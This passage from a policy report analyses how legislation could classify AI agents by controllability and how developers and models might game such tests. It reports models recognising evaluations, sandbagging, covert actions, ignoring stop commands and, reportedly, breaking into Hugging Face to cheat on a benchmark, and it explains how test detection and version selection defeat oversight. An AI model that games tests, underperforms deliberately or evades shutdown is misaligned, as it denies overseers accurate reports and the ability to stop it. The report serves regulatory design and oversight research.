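The Japanese government wanted to save fuel and used weight only to decide how strict to be. A controllability law would have the same flaw if an agent's category depended on something easier to change than controllability, such as whether the manual describes a stop button. Even a real test could have this problem if inspectors always used the same wording for the stop command, because a developer could train an agent to obey that wording and neglect others.

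Legislators can weaken the incentive by raising duties gradually, so that a company gains little by crossing any one line. Japan's 2009 standard is a partial test of this because it had more and narrower steps. The average weight gain at each step was 50 to 92 kg for ordinary cars, compared with 52 to 147 kg under the previous standard. But cars still clustered at nearly every step, and the method exaggerates the improvement because it assumes that no manufacturer moved a car up by more than one step. A smooth slope would remove the clusters, but companies would still have an incentive to change their products to get easier treatment. In the US, the target falls smoothly as the area between a car's wheels grows, so any increase in that area earns a slightly easier target.

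Some duties also can't rise gradually. A regulator can ask for more test runs or inspections, but a developer either needs permission before a release or doesn't. Another option is to drop the categories and hold everyone to one standard. For Japanese cars, this would have halved the cost of compliance if manufacturers could trade credits, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018). Trading works for fuel because a litre saved in one car makes up for a litre wasted in another, but an agent that stops on command doesn't make up for one that won't.

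### Recognising the test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on for them. An emissions test follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel, so the software checked for signs like these. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on board while driving, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the cause. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

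An AI developer could do the same, for instance by training a model to obey stop commands whenever a task resembles a known benchmark. But models may also behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because they can often detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. For a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The same year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated safety audit. In February 2026, Apollo Research didn't give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because an early version mentioned being tested so often that the results would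 have meant little.

Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo reported in December 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99% of a set of multiplication problems when it had a reason to do well, but 34% after reading that a high score would make it lose its mathematical abilities. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as sandbagging or withholding information, in 13% of runs across a range of tests. Additional training reduced this to 0.4%, but the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

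None of this requires a dishonest developer. Kahn and Forlini reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted that, and more likely training had rewarded high scores. Other cases fall between accident and intent. A developer might train an agent on exercises that resemble the official test because they are good exercises, and end up with an agent that does better in the test than at work.

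US emissions law handles this well because it defines a defeat device mainly by its effect. A defeat device is a part of the design that makes emission controls less effective under conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cheat. An AI law could likewise reclassify any agent that is much harder to stop in use than in the test, whatever the reason, and reserve heavy penalties for developers who knowingly created the difference.

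To find such a difference, inspectors need tests that the developer doesn't expect and the model doesn't detect. They could subscribe to an agent like any other customer and interrupt it during ordinary work. But a company can try to spot the inspectors. Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and showed them nonexistent cars in its app. Inspectors also can't casually interrupt an agent that is running a hospital's computers, so the most important situations are the hardest to test unannounced.

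Better detection of sandbagging would help, but it is difficult. In an exercise that AISI published in late 2025, one team trained some of a set of five models to hide their abilities, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Records of real stop commands avoid the problem because there is no test to recognise, but the developer usually keeps these records, and they contain few emergencies.

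### Which version goes to the inspector?

A developer can game a test without a deceptive model by choosing which version to submit. In April 2025, Meta announced that its model Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and said so, though not prominently. The version available for download was later ranked 32nd.

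Researchers found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the leaderboard before that release. Under a legal threshold, repeated attempts would let bad agents pass by luck. An agent that ignores 1% of stop commands has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. If a developer submitted 27 equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 75%. A regulator could prevent this by making developers register every attempt in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, and by counting failed attempts.

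An agent's settings may matter more than its model version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the coding agent has no network access by default and can change files only in the user's current workspace. But users can give it access to particular websites or the whole internet, and can let it run commands outside its protected environment. OpenAI launched the cloud version without network access, then relaxed this because users wanted more flexibility, for example to let the agent install missing software. This is not deceptive, and OpenAI warns users about the risks. Still, a test of the default settings would reveal little about how the agent behaves with access to the whole internet.

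To counter this, regulators would have to test the configurations people actually use, including those used inside the company, where safeguards may be weaker. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them during training and experiments. An inspector who had tested only OpenAI's products would have missed the configuration that attacked Hugging Face.

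There are also too many configurations to test them all if customers can connect their own tools. Even without those tools, ten permissions that a user can switch on or off allow 1,024 combinations, which at 299 runs each would take about 306,000 runs, though a computer could manage that. Testing only the widest permissions that the developer allows would take fewer runs and would usually err on the side of caution. But a customer who never gives an agent internet access would then have to follow rules meant for agents with unrestricted access.

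### Approving without looking

If a law were more lenient towards agents whose actions a person approves, the cheapest way for developers to benefit would be to pay someone to click "approve". The European Commission has already tried to rule this out in its draft guidelines on the Article 6(3) exemption, but whether a review is genuine depends on how the reviewers work in practice.

People who review an automated system's requests or decisions often approve nearly all of them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of its requests for permission. When Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into categories, staff changed fewer than 1 in 100 of its decisions.

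The time reviewers spend on each request is better evidence of whether they are paying attention than how often they approve, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of an agent's requests if 93% were reasonable. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a quick way to handle simple claims. But nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added little to the program's decision.

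Reviewers could easily satisfy a minimum reviewing time by leaving each request open on their screens. Planting faulty requests among the real ones is a better test, but it isn't foolproof. US airport scanners have long inserted fake images of weapons to keep screeners alert, yet in 2015 undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Reviewers may also recognise the planted requests, or notice a fault in a real request and approve it anyway because their employer penalises delays.

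### The Midas Project's allegation

A developer can also leave its system unchanged and argue about the wording of the rule. California's SB 53 makes this tempting because large frontier developers must comply with safety frameworks they write themselves, and they are the first to interpret anything ambiguous in them.

This became an issue within weeks of California's AI safety law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

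OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks, and that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

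OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense for safety, since a model that can hack but can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause trouble. But OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It classed the model as high in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out. It also lacked a definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on proxy tests and concluded that the model fell short. In the system card, OpenAI also advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That may not be long-range autonomy as OpenAI understands it, but outsiders can't easily tell.

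No official ruling on the allegation seems to have followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Fortune (2026) reported renewed doubts about whether OpenAI had implemented the same safeguards. The lawsuit the state filed in November focuses on that attack and similar incidents, and relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", misled the public about its safeguards, and has admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Even if a court agrees, the ruling may not settle what the framework required in February.

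Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. If regulators interpreted safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write clearly, but also to promise less, as xAI did when it dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53 as requiring developers to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. If legislators wrote the threshold themselves, developers would have less room to game it, though they could still argue about any word the law didn't define.

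### Auditors and fines

Outside auditors could check a developer's interpretation as well as its test results, reviewers and settings. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the developer hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor may expect to lose the client if it finds too many problems.

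An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' incentives can matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors hired by the factories reported only 7% of factories as exceeding a limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

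Latham & Watkins expects few firms to be qualified at first, which would make random assignment harder for frontier AI. Auditors also depend on what the company lets them see. Illinois gives them access to whatever they reasonably need but allows developers to restrict note-taking and copying. Even a state using its legal powers may not get the information it wants. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted documents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI did invite two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the Hugging Face incident, but it did so voluntarily.

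Penalties for false statements make it risky for developers to lie about what outsiders can't check, but the current penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, while Illinois and New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat offences. A company must have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as a large developer, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the company thinks it has a one in four chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $250,000, which is probably far less than it would lose by delaying a major release for a week. By comparison, Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion in the US alone for cheating on emissions tests.

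The lawsuit against OpenAI shows that developers have to worry about laws other than SB 53. In August, a group of state attorneys general had also warned the company in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it may have violated consumer protection law. But higher fines wouldn't deter a developer who reads the rules narrowly and believes that reading. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their rules vague enough for several readings to be reasonable.

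### When gaming does some good

Some of the steps a company takes to reach a lower category are legitimate. Suppose a developer tries to avoid an expensive audit by building a mechanism that cuts off an agent's access within a second of a stop command. If the mechanism works, the developer has done what legislators wanted, and its motive doesn't matter. The same goes for carmakers who weaken a lane-centring system's steering to get a lower hazard rating.

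From 2009, car buyers in Japan got a subsidy for any model that met the new fuel-economy target for its weight. A manufacturer could qualify by making a car more efficient or by making it heavy enough for an easier target, but only the first saved fuel. In general, working towards a threshold is useful to the extent that the threshold measures what legislators care about.

A stop mechanism therefore has to work outside the test, with the agent's real permissions and operators. It also has to address the actual weakness, which for the shop's refund agent was that staff rarely noticed faults.

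The developer also mustn't offset the improvement in control by adding risk elsewhere. If a new stop mechanism moves an agent into a lower category, the developer might then give the agent access to customers' bank accounts, because doing so no longer requires asking an auditor first. The agent would be easier to stop than before but could do more damage in the second before it stopped.

A threshold can even make good systems worse, because it doesn't reward developers for exceeding it. If the law requires agents to obey 99% of stop commands, a developer whose agent obeys 99.99% might let that rate fall to 99.1% so that the agent finishes more tasks. The agent would stay in the same category while ignoring 90 times as many stop commands.

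## What would a workable legal definition look like?

Developers have a reason to exploit loose wording in a threshold, so the wording matters as much as the test. Since 2025, campaigners, legislators and an AI company have proposed rules for AI that escapes human control. Most of their definitions measure something other than control, usually capability.

### Machines humans cannot control

In October 2025 a group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses human abilities. They said the prohibition should not be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill on data centres quotes this condition.

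This proposal uses capability to determine which systems the ban covers and controllability to determine when it ends. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build superintelligence. But the proposal doesn't specify how many scientists must agree to form a consensus, and those who think full control is impossible, such as Yampolskiy, would presumably never join one. The proposal is a one-sentence public statement, so it would be unfair to expect the precision of a statute.

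The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, is more detailed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* promotes it as a way to stop "machines humans cannot control". According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if it meets either of two conditions:

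- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

Neither condition depends on whether people can control the system. A perfectly obedient machine with human-level abilities would be illegal. This makes sense if nobody could reliably control a machine with those abilities, because capability would then be a proxy for uncontrollability. But the cut-off is imprecise, and some chatbots already on sale arguably match people across a broad range of tasks.

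Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Many current models have that capacity, as xAI's dishonesty scores showed. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and US courts tolerate less vagueness in laws that carry criminal penalties. The bill addresses control more directly by having a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands".

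Representative Brad Sherman came closer to classifying AI by controllability in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would widen a definition to include any AI process that "may possess" one of several features. These include the capability to cause widespread loss of human control over advanced AI, critical infrastructure or essential government functions, and "indicator properties" of self-awareness, ambition or "shutdown avoidance".

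Testers can look for shutdown avoidance, but the amendment sets no minimum rate. All seven models in the ShutdownMod study ignored some stop requests they couldn't verify, so all seven "may possess" the property. Self-awareness has little to do with control, since a system could be conscious and obedient, or neither.

### Seven ways to lose control

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, contains one of the most detailed definitions of loss of control. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

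- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

A writing assistant that produces 300 words when its user asked for 200 behaves contrary to its instructions, so it meets this definition just as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. If the list were used to classify systems, it would cover practically every language model. The bill avoids that problem by classifying systems by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would use testing to estimate the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control.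 Developers would have to take part in the testing before deploying a model, or pay at least $1 million a day, but they wouldn't need any particular result.

S. 2938 also defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". The definition is too narrow because it requires all three traits, so a system that evaded control by stealing a password but couldn't modify itself wouldn't qualify. It is also too vague, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" are so weak that almost any highly capable agent that can edit its own code might qualify.

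### Agents that nobody can test safely

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) start from the limits of testing. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in the journal Science, they propose that governments prohibit sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Such an agent chooses plans according to how well it expects them to serve a goal over a long period. The argument runs roughly like this:

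1. A capable enough agent of this kind has a reason to stop people from interfering, because interference could keep it from its goal.
2. To find out whether it would act on that reason, testers have to give it a real opportunity, which is dangerous.
3. If they give it only a fake opportunity, it may recognise the test and behave well, so the result means little.
4. Testing therefore can't establish that the agent is safe, and governments shouldn't allow anyone to build it.

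Officials who accept this argument can't use test results as the threshold. Cohen and colleagues propose that they estimate which resources, such as training compute, are enough to build a dangerous agent, and control those resources.

The July 2026 incidents support the second step, since OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models attacked a real company, Hugging Face. The incidents are weaker evidence for the third step, because the models misbehaved openly enough to leave transcripts, so the test revealed a great deal. More capable models may be better at hiding what they would do.

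The proposal gives developers good advance notice, because they know before training whether they will reward a model for results over long periods. But someone has to decide how long is "long". Cohen and colleagues probably meant to include an agent that runs a company for a year, but not one that plans a day of programming.

### What would trigger an emergency order?

Some proposals would let the government stop a model that is already running. The bipartisan *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply after a "covered incident". It lists four kinds: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. The Act's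 examples are more concrete than the list in S. 2938 and include a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of this counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it is unclear whether that exception covers the Hugging Face attack. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exception ended when the models got out of that environment. OpenAI could answer that it was still running a structured test, a term the bill does not define. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind. They could settle the question by limiting the exception to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

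The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also from July, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, even before any harm has occurred. Such risks include a model evading control and thereby contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Act would make "loss of control" a reportable incident even without the death or injury that California requires, but its list of definitions doesn't explain the term.

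Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on about the same scale. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington would make the decision.

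Hashim writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Two proposals from November have much broader triggers. The Governor of California's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" and require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that in September the governor had revived the kill switch idea from a bill he vetoed in 2024. The sponsors of the federal SAFE AI Act published an outline a day after California's recommendations. In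 the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes an emergency authority over models that "pose a serious and immediate danger".

| Proposal | Who could act | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident, including loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
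| Anthropic's draft | A judge in Washington | An imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes |
| California's recommendations | The state | An emergency |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | A serious and immediate danger |

Anthropic's trigger would probably not have covered the July attack, which did far too little harm. California's might have, if an official considered the attack an emergency. Developers have some reason to fear giving officials that discretion. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models after researchers bypassed one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the restriction later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan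 bill* (2026).

A legislator could instead choose a trigger that officials can observe early, such as an agent that keeps running after its operator's stop command or breaks into an outside system. The first order officials issue could be limited and expire within days unless a court extended it. Officials could then act before a catastrophe, and an overreaction would do the developer less harm.

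### Three designs

These drafts suggest three ways to use controllability in a law. It could be the sole criterion that sorts systems into categories. A capability or compute filter could select systems whose developers must then demonstrate control. Or controllability could appear only in duties and incident triggers, as in the AI Kill Switch Act. The designs compare as follows on the six tests for a criterion:

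| Test | Sole criterion | Filter, then proof of control | Duty or trigger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the danger | Partly | Well, if the filter misses little | Partly, and often late |
| Clear | Only with a fixed procedure | Filter yes, proof with a fixed procedure | Depends on the wording |
| Known in advance | No | Coverage yes, result no | Coverage yes |
| Outsiders can check | With access to the system | With access to the system | Mostly after an incident |
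| Stable across contexts | No | Filter yes, proof for one configuration | Coverage yes |
| Resists gaming | Poorly | Moderately | Moderately |

If controllability were the only criterion, the strict category would include a chess program with a broken stop button but exclude a model that obeys a user's request for help building a weapon. Every developer would also have to test its system for controllability to find out whether the law applied.

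Using control only in duties and triggers avoids these problems and is much easier to enact. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop a model and cut off its users. But the bill doesn't require anyone to test beforehand whether these controls work on an agent in the middle of a task, or whether staff would notice that they need to use them.

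The best option overall is to apply a filter first, then require proof of control for the systems it catches. Most developers can tell from the filter that the law doesn't apply to them, and the rest have to show before release that their safeguards work. Controllability still helps classify systems, because it determines which of those caught by the filter people may use and which they may not use yet. Senators considered a looser version in September 2026, under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Without a fixed test, a developer wouldn't know what proof was enough.

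The design depends on a filter that officials can adjust. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to Congress's approval. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold without Congress, but not lower it. Raising it would be the wrong direction if, as Anthropic disclosed, some frontier models now need fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### An illustrative clause

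The following clause, written for this report, illustrates a filter followed by proof of control. Its numbers are examples.

> (1) This section applies to an AI agent that can act on other computer systems without a person approving each action, if its model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or has a capability on the Agency's list. (2) No company may offer such an agent, or use it internally, until it passes the test below in the configuration the company declares. The declaration names the operator, meaning the people who supervise the agent, and states their training and how many agents each supervises. (3) The operator must be able to (a) stop the agent and everything it has started, (b) cut off its access to other systems without its cooperation, and (c) forbid a particular action. (4) Each command must take effect within ten seconds, or any shorter time the Agency sets for faster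 or more dangerous agents. (5) The tester gives the agent the widest permissions in the declaration, issues commands at random points in realistic tasks, in wordings the developer has not seen, and plants faults without warning the operator. (6) The agent passes if the results show, with 95% confidence for each figure, that each type of command fails at most 1% of the time and that the operator stops at least 80% of planted faults before they do irreversible harm. (7) The Agency licenses testers, assigns them at random and pays them from a fund that developers pay into. (8) The company must repeat the test every year, after any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or supervision that could affect the result, and after any failed stop command or unauthorised access in use. (9) Passing the test is no defence against liability or an emergency order.

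Forbidding an action is only a small part of correcting an agent, but a tester can check it without judging the quality of the agent's work. The threshold for stopping planted faults is low, at 80%, because planting them takes people's time. An operator who stops 14 out of 14 has met it, whereas a 99% threshold would require stopping 299 out of 299.

The limit of one failure in 100 is lenient for dangerous agents, so the Agency would need to tighten it for them. Even so, only three of the seven models in the ShutdownMod study failed in less than 1% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, and they could verify the request.

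### A chatbot, a coding agent and published weights

The clause doesn't cover a customer-service chatbot that only answers questions, even if it runs on one of the most capable models, because it can't act on other systems. If the chatbot can issue refunds by itself, the clause covers it. The operator is the shop's support team, and stopping the chatbot is probably easy because it runs on a company's servers.

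Faults are harder to notice at night. The shop in the earlier example, whose staff noticed only 20% of planted faults in time, would fail the test. It could hire more staff or hold every refund above $50 until the next morning. A held refund can still be reversed, so the delay gives staff more time to catch mistakes. To save small shops the cost of testing, the software company could have a standard configuration tested once for all its customers, as long as the test included realistic supervision.

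A coding agent is a harder case because its operator might be a professional team or a student who approves everything. If the company sells to the public, the tester should recruit ordinary customers, as carmakers do with drivers. The company could declare two configurations, one with internet access and one without. If the agent passed only without access, the company could sell that version while it improved the other.

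The time limit may also cause trouble, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could do more damage than letting it finish. The company would therefore have to design such a task in steps that the agent can safely abandon. After a routine update, the tester can rerun the stop commands automatically and needs to repeat the planted faults only if the update could affect supervision.

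The clause also covers internal use, so it would have applied to OpenAI's research model if it met the filter. That configuration might well have failed the part about supervision, because staff let the test continue after an alert in June.

With published weights, the clause applies to each company that builds an agent from them, because that company can supervise and stop its own copy. It doesn't cover private individuals, and a criminal who downloads the weights won't apply for a test. Other drafts have the same gap:

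- The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, which might not include a developer that only publishes weights.
- An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control", according to the California State Assembly. A downloaded copy isn't.
- The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a change that may call for a new risk assessment. Its emergency orders extend to modified versions of a model, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them.

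A law therefore needs a separate rule on publication, and capability is a better basis for it than controllability. If developers had to prove control over every future copy, nobody could publish the weights of a model above the filter. That restriction would be reasonable for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but excessive for many others, because open models can also be useful. Hugging Face, for example, used one to defend itself.

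### False assurance

Passing a test could persuade customers and officials that an agent is safer than it is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects to a proposed federal framework partly because the framework's evaluations and audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act concedes that testers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe".

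Supporters want to license private verifiers because somebody has to develop the tests quickly. This is a good reason to start, but the verifiers need an incentive to find problems. The FRONTIER Act would protect them from most lawsuits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct. But a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

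The illustrative clause guarantees less than the framework the Institute criticises. Testers can already measure whether an agent stops and whether staff notice planted faults, and a certificate could state the tested configuration instead of calling the agent "safe". The alternative can also create false assurance, because developers now vouch for their own safeguards.

The objection is much stronger for a system that could deceive its testers and cause a catastrophe with a single failure. The clause shouldn't be the only barrier for such systems, and a legislator who expects them soon has reason to add strict containment or a ban based on capability.

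### Advantage to large firms

Testing costs roughly the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Large firms can also spare staff to deal with regulators and may get the first appointments with a small number of licensed testers. In a draft federal statute, Dean W. Ball makes the related complaint that differing state rules impede competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities".

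Legislators usually respond by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act applies its outside safety assessments only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This protects competition, but a smaller company's agent may be just as hard to stop. It would be better to exempt agents that can do little harm, as the clause does for chatbots that only answer questions, and to base contributions to the testing fund on revenue, so that a startup pays less for the same test.

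Large firms may also gain if they help write the test, a reasonable worry when a leading developer is circulating its own bill in Congress. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and that independent audits be mandatory (ARI, 2026). Officials will still need developers' technical advice, but they could publish it and let smaller companies and outside researchers challenge a proposed test before it takes effect.
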